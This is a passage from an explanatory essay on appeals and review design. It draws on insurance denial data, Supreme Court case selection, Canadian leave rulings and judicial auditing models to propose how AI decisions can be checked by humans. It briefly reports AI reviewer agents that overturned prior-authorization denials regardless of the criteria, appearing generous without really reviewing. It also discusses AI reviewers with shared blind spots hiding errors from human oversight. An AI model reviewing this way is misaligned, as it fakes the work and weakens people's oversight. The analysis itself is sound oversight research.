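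We can't tell from the 80.7% success rate how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. Suppose that insurers reverse a denial on appeal exactly when it was wrong. If w is the share of denials that are wrong and q is the share of wronged patients who appeal, then the share of all denials that end in reversal is wq. In 2024 that share was 11.5% × 80.7%, or 9.3%. The same figures would result if 9.3% of denials were wrong and every wronged patient appealed, or if 80.7% were wrong and only 11.5% of wronged patients appealed.

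To separate w from q, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. The US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), using a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts, and physicians where the question was medical, reviewed 247 files and found that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Only 2.8% of denials both met the rules and had been reversed within three months, so about four-fifths of the wrong denials stood. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that anyone appealed, so the remaining errors stood because nobody appealed them.

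The table applies several assumptions to the 4.1 million denials of 2024.

| Assumption | Wrong denials that nobody appealed |
|---|---|
| Every wronged patient appealed | 0 |
| 13.3% of denials were wrong, and every reversal corrected one of them | about 165,000 |
| 13.3% were wrong, and four-fifths of these stood, as in 2019 | about 430,000 |
| Unappealed denials were wrong as often as insurers reversed appealed ones | about 2.9 million |

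The estimate of 430,000 seems the most plausible, though it is rough. Sampling error in the 13.3% alone gives a range of about 290,000 to 620,000. The number may also have fallen since 2019, because patients now appeal more often and, since 2024, a federal rule has required insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Insurers' stricter in-house criteria had caused many of the wrong denials in the sample.

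The estimate of 165,000 assumes that insurers reverse only wrong denials, which the 2019 figures contradict. That year patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers reversed more than 80% of those, or at least 6% of all denials. That is about twice the 2.8% that the inspectors found were both wrong and reversed. The two figures cover different sets of insurers, but they suggest that many successful appeals were against denials that were correct given the information on file at the time.

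This could happen in at least two ways. The doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, or the insurer may have preferred to give in. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. Medicaid managed care plans and Affordable Care Act marketplace plans have no such automatic step, and in 2025 they reversed only 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively.

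### Higher stakes bring more appeals

The same KFF analysis gives figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay, based on the watchdog's 2026 reports. The costs are average payments in traditional Medicare in 2023.

| Type of care | Cost per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
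| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

This is roughly what Shavell's model predicts, since people appeal weaker cases when the stakes are higher. But insurers also have more reason to keep refusing payment for a $43,000 stay, and three types of care are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

The 95% for skilled nursing facilities is hard to defend. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that one contractor, naviHealth, processed half of these requests, and that insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. According to Connole, the insurers' trade association objected that the Inspector General had ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of such care. That variation may be a good reason to check requests carefully, but it doesn't explain why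 insurers reverse so many of the denials on appeal.

When nearly every appeal succeeds, whether a patient gets care depends mostly on whether they persist, rather than on the merits of their case. Even patients who win their appeals lose time. For the three kinds of care in the table, an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

### Who stays silent

In marketplace plans, patients hardly ever appeal. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports about 263,000 appeals of 85 million denied claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, or 0.3%. Many of those denials were for administrative reasons such as a duplicate claim, so patients often had nothing to gain by appealing. Many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of marketplace enrollees knew they could take a denial to an outside reviewer.

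Appealing also takes money and effort. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, cite a study in which appealing cost about half of the denied revenue. At that price, a hospital that cares only about money should not appeal unless it has at least an even chance of winning, so it will leave many wrong denials unchallenged.

The economists Alex Hoagland and Michal Horný studied 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019. Patients from most racial and ethnic minorities were less likely than white patients to contest a denial but more likely to win if they did, according to Medical Economics (2025). We would expect this pattern if they appealed only when their case was especially strong, which would mean that more of their good claims go unheard. Patients from households earning under $50,000 a year also contested fewer denials, but they won slightly less often, about 48%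 of the time against 52% for households above $100,000, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025). Poorer patients may have weaker claims, or they may get less help presenting them, which is the problem in Hübert's model of litigants with unequal resources.

Insurers also deny poorer patients' claims more often. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* reports that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive-care claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. A developer who retrained an AI system on successful appeals against its denials would therefore learn least about the patients it denies most often. Pooling appeals, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, would not solve this, because the pool would contain too few of these patients'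 cases. The developer would also need to review a random sample of unappealed denials, as the inspectors did.

Of the design choices above, the figures support helping appellants over charging them fees. A fee makes sense when too many people with bad cases appeal, but in health insurance the larger problem seems to be that people with good cases don't appeal. This could change if AI tools make appeals take almost no effort to write, because people with bad cases might then appeal too.

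### What the law requires

Recent US health insurance laws mostly require human review earlier than Cohen and colleagues would. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or other qualified professional decide that care is not medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care on that basis. A 2025 Arizona law, effective from July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. In January 2026, the federal government began testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states, and it has said licensed clinicians will make the final decision to refuse authorization. According to the American Academy of Pain Medicine's *Seniors Act and Medicare Advantage Prior Authorization*, a bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare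 Advantage insurers report how often they use AI in prior authorization decisions.

Under laws like California's, a proposed refusal triggers human review, so a wronged patient doesn't need to know their rights or find the energy to appeal. But reviewing every denial takes much more work than reviewing only appeals. In Medicare Advantage in 2024, it would have meant reviewing 7.7% of all decisions instead of 0.9%. Both are one-sided review, because neither catches wrong approvals, and insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests that year.

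General laws on automated decisions are closer to human review only on appeal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a company is allowed to make such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules that generally require companies to let people opt out of the use of automated systems for decisions about jobs, loans or health care, starting in 2027. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. These rights depend on people using them, and the insurance figures suggest that most won't.

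### Reviewers who have already seen the AI's verdict

A person reviewing an appeal knows what the AI decided, and this may influence their judgment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested how much seeing an AI's rating first affects people's judgment. In an online experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the chance of guilt as high, medium or low. Half saw a supposed AI system's rating before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards. The AI's rating was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

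In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing the rating got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The first group then saw the rating and could confirm or change it as their final verdict. Only 43% of them got the final verdict right, not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the rating first and responded to it directly. So forming an opinion beforehand did little to protect them from the AI's error.

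Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's answer outright. Another 67 chose "medium", a compromise between the witnesses' answer and the AI's. A reviewer of insurance denials might compromise in a similar way by approving ten therapy sessions when the patient needed fourteen.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the test with 260 people, who rated the chance of guilt in nine cases from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and people who saw it first gave 28. After both groups had seen the ratings, 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others correctly judged all three cases that the AI had got wrong.

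When the AI was right, seeing its rating first improved accuracy in the small experiment but made no significant difference in the larger one. Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers may therefore make them less accurate when it is right, but this should matter less for appeals than for routine checks, because the AI is wrong more often in the cases that people appeal. The participants were members of the public, and no one argued against the AI. A medical reviewer who reads a patient's objection might be less swayed by the AI's verdict, though these experiments did not test that.

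Using another AI system as the reviewer can introduce the opposite bias. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) gave 11 prior-authorization appeals to two simple AI agents. One decided six correctly and the other five, and they tended to overturn the denial whether or not the patient met the criteria. Eleven cases is a very small sample, but an agent that behaved this way would seem generous to patients without really reviewing their appeals.

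Designers can protect human reviewers by withholding the AI's verdict and reasons until the reviewers have recorded their own decision. As with hiding the fact of an appeal, designers would have to mix in other cases, including some that the AI approved. Withholding the verdict works only when the reviewer decides the case afresh. A reviewer who is supposed to change only clear errors has to see the original decision, so on questions where the AI is usually better, such as the spot on the X-ray, designers have to accept some influence from its verdict.

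The first reviewer also shouldn't settle a disagreement with the AI, since participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer lost most of their advantage at that step. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting a third party decide, such as an outside auditor or a committee. But if wronged patients bring most of the appeals, a good reviewer will disagree with the AI in most of them, and each disagreement will need a second person. A version that needs fewer people would let the first reviewer's blind judgment stand and call in someone else only when that reviewer is unsure or the stakes are high.

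## Courts that choose which appeals to hear

A higher tier that can't keep up with appeals of right can use discretionary review instead. It takes a short request in each case and chooses which cases to hear in full. The US Supreme Court works almost entirely this way, and political scientists have studied its choices since the 1960s.

### How the Supreme Court chooses

The loser in a federal court of appeals, or in a state's highest court if the case depends on a question of federal law, can file a petition for certiorari, which asks the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Most of the justices pool their law clerks, who are usually recent law graduates. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all the justices in the pool, summarising the case and recommending whether to take it. The Chief Justice then circulates a list of petitions worth discussing, and any justice can add to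 it. The court refuses the rest, the great majority, without discussion.

The justices vote on the listed petitions at about two dozen private conferences a year, according to SCOTUSblog's *Petitions We're Watching*. Four of the nine votes are enough to take a case, so a minority can get a question heard that the majority would rather not hear. For more than a decade, the court has generally held a petition over to at least one more conference before granting it. This gives the clerks time to find any flaw, such as a missed deadline, that would keep the justices from answering the question.

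The court's year, or term, begins in October. *The Statistics* (2025), an annual count in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives these figures for the 2024 term:

| Type of petition | Considered | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee paid | 1,369 | 64 | 4.7% |
| Fee waived | 2,652 | 4 | 0.2% |
| All | 4,021 | 68 | 1.7% |

People who can't afford the fee file most of the petitions, and many of them are prisoners without a lawyer. A paid petition was about 31 times as likely to succeed as an unpaid one. Weaker cases probably explain much of this gap, but a clerk sees mainly what the petitioner wrote, so a strong case can look weak if a prisoner presents it badly.

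People filed 1,432 paid and 2,702 unpaid petitions with the US Supreme Court in its 2025 term, according to *Questions presented*, a page on the docket-tracking website Supreme Court Report. The court agreed to hear 59 cases for that term, according to Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026). Buehler (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low* that the court had not heard argument in so few cases since the Civil War.

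### What makes a petition succeed

In 1963, Joseph Tanenhaus and colleagues proposed that Supreme Court justices, who can't study every petition closely, look for a few cues that one deserves attention. The main cues were a request by the federal government, disagreement among lower-court judges, and a civil liberties issue. In the later research that Kastellec reviews, the best-known predictor is a conflict between federal courts of appeals, which makes the Supreme Court substantially more likely to take a case. There are 13 of these courts, also called circuits, and none has to follow the others. A federal statute can therefore mean one thing in Texas and another in California until the Supreme Court settles it.

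Recent data show the effect of a government request. Supreme Court Report's *The Counsel Table* lists how often the lawyers who file the most paid petitions succeeded between the 2017 and 2025 terms. Prelogar and Francisco each served as Solicitor General, the federal government's lawyer at the Supreme Court. The other three are leading lawyers in private practice.

| Lawyer | Cases | Granted | Share granted |
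|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Prelogar (government) | 90 | 47 | 52% |
| Noel Francisco (government) | 67 | 26 | 39% |
| Kannon Shanmugam | 65 | 16 | 25% |
| Paul Clement | 118 | 26 | 22% |
| Neal Katyal | 59 | 7 | 12% |

The website's base rate for paid petitions is 4.1%, so the two government lawyers together succeeded about 11 times as often as the average petitioner. But they succeeded only about 2.3 times as often as the three private lawyers, who also have the skill and the standing to choose promising cases. Comparing them with the average petitioner therefore exaggerates the effect of the government's name alone.

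The Solicitor General's office also screens its own cases, turning down most requests from government agencies to petition the court. Because it appears before the court every term, it would lose credibility by bringing weak cases. Debate-trained AI critics that object to every solution face no such penalty for weak objections. A designer could limit how many human reviews each critic can request per week, and raise the limit for critics whose earlier requests proved worthwhile.

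### Wrong decisions and important questions

The Supreme Court's rules state that the Court rarely takes a case merely because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule. Most of the cues above are better evidence that a question matters than that a decision is wrong. A conflict between two circuits shows that the question keeps coming up and that at least one circuit has the law wrong, but it doesn't show which one. A dissent in the court below may point to a mistake or just to a hard question.

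Briefs from outside groups, such as trade associations and civil rights organisations, are mostly a sign that a case is important. Caldeira and Wright found in 1988 that these briefs made the Supreme Court more likely to take a case even when they urged it to refuse. When an industry pays lawyers to oppose review, it shows the court that a lot of money depends on the case.

The break-even rule for error correction leaves this kind of importance out, but we can add it. Let N be the number of later decisions that a ruling will govern, and let δ be the amount by which it lowers their error rate. Review is then worth its cost when

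L × (ea − (1 − e)b) + NδL > k

The reviewer from the earlier example fixes 80% of wrong decisions and spoils 5% of right ones. If a refund decision has 1,000 at stake and only a 2% chance of being wrong, a review that affects only that decision loses 33 on average, before counting the review's cost of 20. But if the ruling also clarifies the policy for 500 similar requests and lowers their error rate from 10% to 8%, it saves 10,000. A bad ruling could instead raise the error rate across all 500 requests, making δ negative, so a reviewer who sets policy should spend much more time on each case than one who only corrects errors.

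The political scientist H. W. Perry interviewed justices and their clerks for a 1991 book and found that they look for a "good vehicle", meaning a case that raises the question cleanly, and avoid cases with "bad facts". An AI company that wants to settle its policy on late refund requests should likewise choose an ordinary late request. A ruling on a late request that is probably also fraudulent would give the system little guidance about honest customers, even though such a request may look more alarming.

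The choice of case can also determine how much the court decides. In October 2026 the justices agreed to consider whether the government may deny bond hearings to immigrants who entered unlawfully, even if they did so decades ago. Vladeck (2026) explains in *Closing the Book on OT2025* that the justices took a different case from the one the government had recommended. The case they took raises only the meaning of the statute, so they can decide it without ruling on whether the policy violates the constitution.

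When dozens of petitions raise the same question, a court can settle it by hearing one suitable case. Mithun Mansinghani, who was Oklahoma's chief appellate lawyer, filed petitions in 56 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court held 42 of them over for another conference but granted only two. Dozens of the petitions arose from a single 2020 ruling about crimes on tribal land, and in 2022 the court took one of these and refused nearly all the others. A low grant rate is therefore weak evidence that the petitions raised unimportant questions.

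The Supreme Court still corrects some plain errors through summary reversals, in which the justices overturn a ruling based on the petition papers, without full briefs or oral argument. In *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, Vladeck counted eight so far in the 2025 term, compared with two in the previous term and none in the one before that. AI pipelines could similarly keep two queues, one for quickly correcting decisions that look wrong and another for questions that keep dividing reviewers. Rulings on the second queue would take longer and apply to later cases.

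### How long to wait before settling a conflict

If a higher court settles a question at the first sign of disagreement, it loses the chance to learn more by waiting. Each lower court that considers the question independently adds evidence about which rule is better. But while the conflict stays open, people in different regions live under different rules. Clark and Kastellec (2013) treat the higher court's choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which the decision-maker must choose when to stop collecting information and act.

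In their model, as Kastellec describes it, lower courts choose one of two rules, and the Supreme Court learns from their choices. Suppose both rules seem equally good at first, and each lower court independently picks the better one 70% of the time. The odds that the leading rule is better are then (0.7/0.3)^d, where d is how many more courts chose it than chose the other rule.

| Courts for and against the leading rule | Lead (d) | Chance that the leading rule is better |
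|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 70% |
| 3–1 | 2 | 84% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 93% |

Only the lead matters here, so a 5–3 split is as informative as a 3–1 split. Suppose adopting the worse rule causes a loss of 100, each period of open conflict causes a loss of 4, and one more court rules in each period. The best policy is then to wait until one rule leads by two courts.

If the first two courts disagree, the split is 1–1 and the Supreme Court would do no better than a coin toss if it ruled then. Waiting for a lead of two takes about 3.4 more courts on average. The continued conflict adds a loss of about 14, but the expected loss from a wrong choice falls by about 34. If the first three courts agree and the fourth disagrees, the lead is already two. Waiting for a lead of three would add a loss of about 12 on average and reduce the expected loss from a wrong choice by only about 8, so the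 Supreme Court should step in at once. If the conflict instead caused a loss of 10 per period, a lead of one would be enough.

The model's main prediction is that the Supreme Court is more likely to resolve a conflict immediately if several courts have already ruled when the conflict appears. Clark and Kastellec report evidence for this. The result fits the learning account, but another plausible explanation is that questions several courts have already answered come up often, and the justices take them quickly for that reason alone.

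Other evidence also suggests that the justices learn from the courts below. Kastellec cites research by Lindquist and Klein finding that the justices tend to side with the majority of circuits when they resolve a conflict. But the size of the majority is informative only if the courts reached their views independently, and Klein found that appeals judges often adopt the reasoning of colleagues in other circuits. If two of the three agreeing courts copied the first, a 3–1 split contains no more evidence than a 1–1 split, and the 84% in the table falls to 50%.

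### Why the Supreme Court usually reverses

In the 2024 term, the justices decided 59 certiorari cases with full opinions. They reversed the lower court's decision in 31, set it aside in 13 and upheld it in 15, according to *The Statistics*. They thus reversed or set aside about 75% of the decisions. Ballotpedia, which counts slightly differently, puts the average since 2007 at 71.4%.

Part of this is a selection effect, and Deborah Beim (2016) models how it arises. In Beim's model, the Supreme Court has to choose a liberal, moderate or conservative doctrine without being sure which is best. Two lower courts have ruled, and the Supreme Court can review only one of the cases. It can't see the arguments the parties made there, but it can infer something about them from the rulings. According to Kastellec's summary, the court is most likely to review a case from the side it eventually rules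 against, because that case is more informative.

Similarly, a careful manager who leans towards approving a project would learn little from another memo in favour, so they might read the memo against it, which could contain a reason to stop. Usually that memo won't change the manager's mind. A court that selects cases this way would reverse most of them even if the lower courts were usually right. In a conflict where three circuits have the law right and one has it wrong, the court would take the case from the circuit that has it wrong and reverse, for a reversal rate of 100%.

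Reversal counts for individual courts are even harder to interpret. In the 2024 term, the justices reversed or set aside all eight of the rulings they reviewed in full from the Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three nearby states. That court disposes of thousands of appeals a year, and the justices chose those eight for their own reasons. Overley (2026) reported in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* that the justices found fault with the courts of appeals less often in the 2025 term. That drop, too, may reflect only which cases they took.

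### When a permission stage is worth having

Choosing cases also takes time and isn't always worth it. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) compares three options after a trial: stop, appeal directly, or first ask for permission to appeal. In its example, a reversal is worth $250,000 to society, a full appeal costs all involved a total of $100,000, and a permission stage costs $20,000. The permission stage refines the court's estimate of the chance of reversal to either 10% or 90%. At 10%, a full appeal isn't worth its cost, so the case ends. At 90%, the appeal goes ahead, with an expected net gain of $125,000.

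If q is the loser's chance of reversal at the outset, the chance of getting the favourable estimate must be (q − 0.1)/0.8 for the numbers to be consistent. The net value of each option is then:

| Chance of reversal at the outset | Ask permission first | Appeal directly | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$12,188 | −$62,500 | Stop |
| 30% | $11,250 | −$25,000 | Ask permission |
| 50% | $42,500 | $25,000 | Ask permission |
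| 80% | $89,375 | $100,000 | Appeal directly |

Stopping is the best option when the odds are below 23%, asking permission is best between 23% and 69%, and appealing directly is best above 69%. At low odds, even the cheap permission check is a waste. At high odds, the court would almost certainly grant permission, so asking first just adds $20,000 to the bill. In the middle range, asking is worth the cost because the answer could change what happens next.

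Shavell would let the losing side choose between the two routes, since it knows most about its own chances at the start. No legal system in the article's survey offers this choice. In the US, where about three-quarters of appeals fail, Shavell thinks many losers would take the cheaper route and drop the case if the court refused permission. Shavell would still let the Supreme Court refuse appeals, because much of the value of its rulings goes to people outside the case, and a litigant has little reason to care whether a ruling settles a conflict between circuits.

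Losers also don't pay the full cost of an appeal. If their own share is $40,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to them, they will appeal directly whenever the chance of reversal is above 16%, even though a direct appeal is worth its total cost only above 40%. In principle, a fee could make up the difference, but the insurance figures show what can go wrong when appealing is already too hard.

An AI pipeline could use the same three ranges without asking anyone to choose. It would leave alone decisions that are probably right, send doubtful ones to a cheap second model or a junior reviewer, and send very likely wrong ones straight to an expert. Many pipelines run every case through the same sequence of checks, which wastes time on cases that clearly need an expert.

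Shavell's example assumes that the permission stage sorts cases well. Suppose instead that it sorts correctly in a share r of cases and grants or refuses at random in the rest. For a loser with a 50% chance of reversal, the net value of asking permission in dollars is

62,500r + 12,500(1 − r) − 20,000

This is higher than the $25,000 from a direct appeal only if r is above 65%, so a permission stage can be worse than none even when it costs a fifth as much as a full appeal. At r = 0, when the gatekeeper decides by coin toss, the permission stage loses $7,500 per case.

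### The luck of the draw in Canada

Canada's refugee system gives some idea of how unreliable a court's selection of cases can be. Refugee claimants who lose before the Immigration and Refugee Board can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but they first need the court's permission, called leave. A single judge decides whether to grant it, usually on paper and without giving reasons, and a claimant who is refused can't appeal. Mactavish (2015), then a judge of the court, explained that the test is whether the claimant has a "fairly arguable case". The court doesn't grant refugee status itself, so if a claimant gets leave and wins, the case usually goes back to the board for a new decision.

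Rehaag (2012), in *Judicial Review of Refugee Determinations*, used about 23,000 applications from 2005 to 2010 to examine how much the result depended on the judge. One judge granted leave in 77% of cases and another in 1%. Most judges were less extreme, but more than 36% had a grant rate that was either at least 50% above the average or less than half of it. Double Aspect's *Federal Court Roulette* (2012) noted that several judges granted more than 25% of applications while some others granted fewer than 5%. Judges also differed in how often they sided with claimants at the full hearing, so an applicant's chances depended partly on which judge was assigned at each stage.

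Chance alone can't explain differences of this size. A judge who decided 200 applications and had a true grant rate of 15% would almost always grant between 10% and 20% of them. Some of the spread could exist because certain judges received stronger files. But if the files were broadly similar, the judges with the highest and lowest grant rates would have disagreed on at least 76% of them, the gap between their rates. Rehaag also considered other explanations, including which party had appointed the judge, and concluded that outcomes too often depended on who decided the case.

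For *Not Just the Luck of the Draw?*, Liew, Zambelli and colleagues read 50 of the applications in Rehaag's data by hand, looking for causes that might not show up in the statistics, such as incompetent lawyers. Bad lawyers could plausibly cause strong claims to fail, and clerks or judges who read only the written file can't easily make up for them. But 50 files are too few to measure the effect, and lawyers' mistakes would explain the differences between judges only if some judges received many more of the badly prepared files.

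In response to Rehaag's findings, Mactavish acknowledged the variation between judges and said that the court was working on a more consistent approach. Rehaag then repeated the study with more than 33,000 online court records from 2008 to 2016 and found that outcomes still depended heavily on the judge. In 2014 judges granted leave in 24.9% of cases about risks to the claimant and 18.3% of other immigration cases. These averages don't show how much judges differed, because an average near 25% could mean that every judge granted a quarter of applications or that a quarter of the judges granted all of them and the rest granted none.

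One remedy is to have a second judge read each application and to grant leave if either judge would. If each judge independently misses 30% of good cases, the two together miss only 9%. This doubles the reading and lets more weak cases through, but it still makes sense where a wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution and a wrongful grant only leads to an unnecessary hearing. The US Supreme Court's four-vote rule has a similar effect, since a petition doesn't depend on any single justice's view.

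### Disagreement between AI reviewers

Conflict between courts suggests a simple way to choose which AI decisions a person should review. Several AI reviewers assess each decision independently, and a person reviews those on which they disagree. This method doesn't rely on a model's own statement of how confident it is. Running another model usually costs little, and a company can collect several opinions in seconds, whereas the Supreme Court may wait years for another circuit to rule.

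The trigger works well only if the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each judge whether the same 1,000 decisions are right, and each makes 100 mistakes. In the first column below, their mistakes are independent. In the second, a shared blind spot causes all three to make the same 50 mistakes, and their other mistakes are independent.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared |
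|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree, so a person looks | 270 | 142 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 1 | 50 |

Each reviewer has the same accuracy in both columns, but the shared blind spot raises the number of errors that no person sees from about 1 to 50. The reviewers also agree more often, and the human workload falls by almost half. A manager who tracked only the rate of disagreement could easily mistake the shared weakness for an improvement.

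Three copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for three circuit courts, and even models from different companies may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages. Reviewers should at least give their answers before seeing one another's, because a copied answer adds no evidence, just as when one court copies another. Like AI debaters, reviewers also tend to work from the same file, so it may help more to give them different information. For example, one could check the customer's account history and another the warehouse's records.

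Disagreements between reviewers also have to be sorted by cause. If reviewers split over a single refund, one of them may only have misread a date, but a split over every refund for a product that arrived late but undamaged suggests that the policy is unclear. The company could let a few dozen of these cases build up before ruling on the question, to see what the reviewers disagree about, as long as it can later correct any refunds it wrongly refuses in the meantime.

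Whatever chooses the cases for human review, whether a model or a junior employee, needs testing too. Comparing two gatekeepers' grant rates helps, but giving them the same files is a better test, because two gatekeepers who each send up 20% of cases will disagree on 40% of all cases if they choose entirely different ones. Courts can rarely do this with real applicants, but a company can run the same 500 files through a gatekeeping model several times, changing the order of the documents or the customer's name, and count how often the answer changes.

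A consistent gatekeeper can still be inaccurate, since it can refuse the same good cases every time. Finding those cases requires someone to review a random sample of its refusals, as the inspectors did with insurance denials. Suppose it refuses 950 out of 1,000 cases, and a person who examines 50 of the refusals at random finds 3 that should have gone up. The best estimate is that it missed 57 in total, but with so small a sample the true number could be from about 12 to 157. A company that wants to know how many good cases its gatekeeper misses will have to set aside enough reviewer time for a larger sample.

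## Checking lower judges who have leanings of their own

A gatekeeper who turns away a good case may have misread it, but a lower judge may also defy the higher court's rule on purpose, as the agency view assumes. The higher court can't easily tell when this has happened, because the lower judge knows facts from hearing the case that the higher court can learn only by spending time on a review.

Cameron, Segal and Songer (2000), in *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy*, modelled how the US Supreme Court can choose cases in this situation, using police searches as their example. US courts can exclude evidence from a trial if the police got it through an unreasonable search, and a liberal court will find a search unreasonable more readily than a conservative one. Some facts are easy to see from outside, such as whether the police searched a home or a car and whether they had a warrant.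 It is harder to judge whether they had good enough grounds for suspicion (probable cause).

Suppose a conservative Supreme Court oversees a liberal appeals court that is deciding whether to admit evidence from a search. If the appeals court admits the evidence, the Supreme Court can leave the case alone, because a search that satisfies a liberal court will also satisfy a conservative one. Cameron and colleagues call this the "Nixon goes to China" principle, after the president whose visit there was convincing because he was a known anti-communist. If the appeals court excludes the evidence, the search may have been outrageous, or the judges may just be following their own preference.

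### How often to review a suspicious decision

Suppose 100 searches look alike from outside. Both courts would admit the evidence in 40 of them and exclude it in 30. The other 30 are disputed, because the appeals court wants to exclude the evidence and the Supreme Court wants to admit it. Each court loses 1 point for an outcome that is wrong by its own standards. The Supreme Court also loses 0.4 points for each review, and the appeals court loses an extra 1 point for the embarrassment of each reversal.

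If the appeals court excluded the evidence in all 30 disputed cases, the Supreme Court would consider half of its 60 exclusions wrong and would find it worthwhile to review every one. But if the appeals court expected every exclusion to be reviewed, it would comply, and the reviews would be wasted. In the stable outcome, the appeals court defies the Supreme Court in 20 disputed cases, so 40% of its 50 exclusions are wrong, and the Supreme Court does equally well whether or not it reviews an exclusion. The Supreme Court reviews half of them, which leaves the appeals court indifferent between defying and complying.

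In general, the Supreme Court reviews suspicious decisions with probability 1/(1 + ε), where ε is how much the lower court minds a reversal relative to a wrong outcome. If the appeals court minded a reversal only a quarter as much as a wrong outcome (ε = 0.25), the Supreme Court would have to review 80% of the exclusions.

When ε is 1, the Supreme Court reviews 25 cases, reverses 10 decisions and lets 10 defiant ones stand. If it spread the same 25 reviews at random over all 100 cases, each exclusion would have a 25% chance of review. The appeals court would defy the Supreme Court in all 30 disputed cases, and about 22 of those decisions would stand. The benefit of targeted review comes entirely from the 10 cases in which the appeals court complies, since the reviews themselves only break even.

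The reversal rate is 40% here because a review is 40% as bad as a wrong outcome. The rate would still be 40% if 60 cases were disputed instead of 30, so it is a poor measure of how much the two courts disagree.

The appeals court can also escape review when the visible facts favor the ruling it prefers. Suppose both courts would exclude the evidence in 60 cases instead of 30. Even if the appeals court defied the Supreme Court by excluding the evidence in all 30 disputed cases, only a third of its exclusions would be wrong, which is too few to justify a review.

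### The test on search cases

Cameron and colleagues tested the model on 273 search cases that losing parties took to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, when the Court was more conservative than most appeals courts. They scored how intrusive each search looked from outside, and used the background of the judge who wrote the opinion, including who appointed them, to estimate the judge's leaning.

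| Appeals court's decision | Estimated chance of Supreme Court review |
|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | Near 0, rising to about 15% for the most intrusive searches |
| Excluded it, liberal judge | About 50% however intrusive the search |
| Excluded it, more conservative judge | About 50% for less intrusive searches, 18% for more intrusive ones |

The large gap between admissions and exclusions fits the model, but it could also reflect differences in who petitions. When a court excludes evidence, the loser is usually the government, whose petitions succeed far more often than average. When a court admits evidence, the loser is a defendant, who often can't afford the filing fee. The analysis did not control for who brought the petition.

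Comparing liberal with more conservative judges is a better test, because the government is usually the petitioner in both groups. The estimated drop from 50% to 18% is in the direction the model predicts, but it is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Cameron and colleagues also note that they tested a single area of law under one chief justice, with crude measures of ideology.

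The justices may also judge an appeals court by its overall record. Lindquist, Haire and Songer found in *Supreme Court Auditing of the US Courts of Appeals* that the Supreme Court's reviews respond to a circuit's dissent and reversal rates and to how far its goals conflict with the justices' own.

### Dissent as a warning

A judge on an appeals panel who disagrees with the other two can publish a dissent, which can warn a higher court that the majority has broken that court's rule. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec modelled such warnings in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014) and found them most informative when they are rare, even though the dissenter in the model is always truthful and dissents only from rulings that the higher court would reverse.

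In the model, some defiant rulings do more harm than others in the eyes of the higher court. The majority gains least from the most harmful ones, because those are the cases where its own view is only slightly on the other side. As an example, suppose that:

- harm ranges from 0 to 15, with every level equally common
- the majority's gain from a defiant ruling is 15 minus the harm
- a reversal costs the majority 3
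- the cost of a review varies evenly between 0 and 10, and only the higher court knows it

The higher court sees the dissent but not the harm, so it reviews the case if the average harm in such cases outweighs the effort of a review.

| Judge dissents when harm is at least | Chance that a dissent leads to review | Greatest harm the majority will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 72% | 7.2 |
| 6 | 70% | 8 |
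| 2 | 61% | 10.3 |

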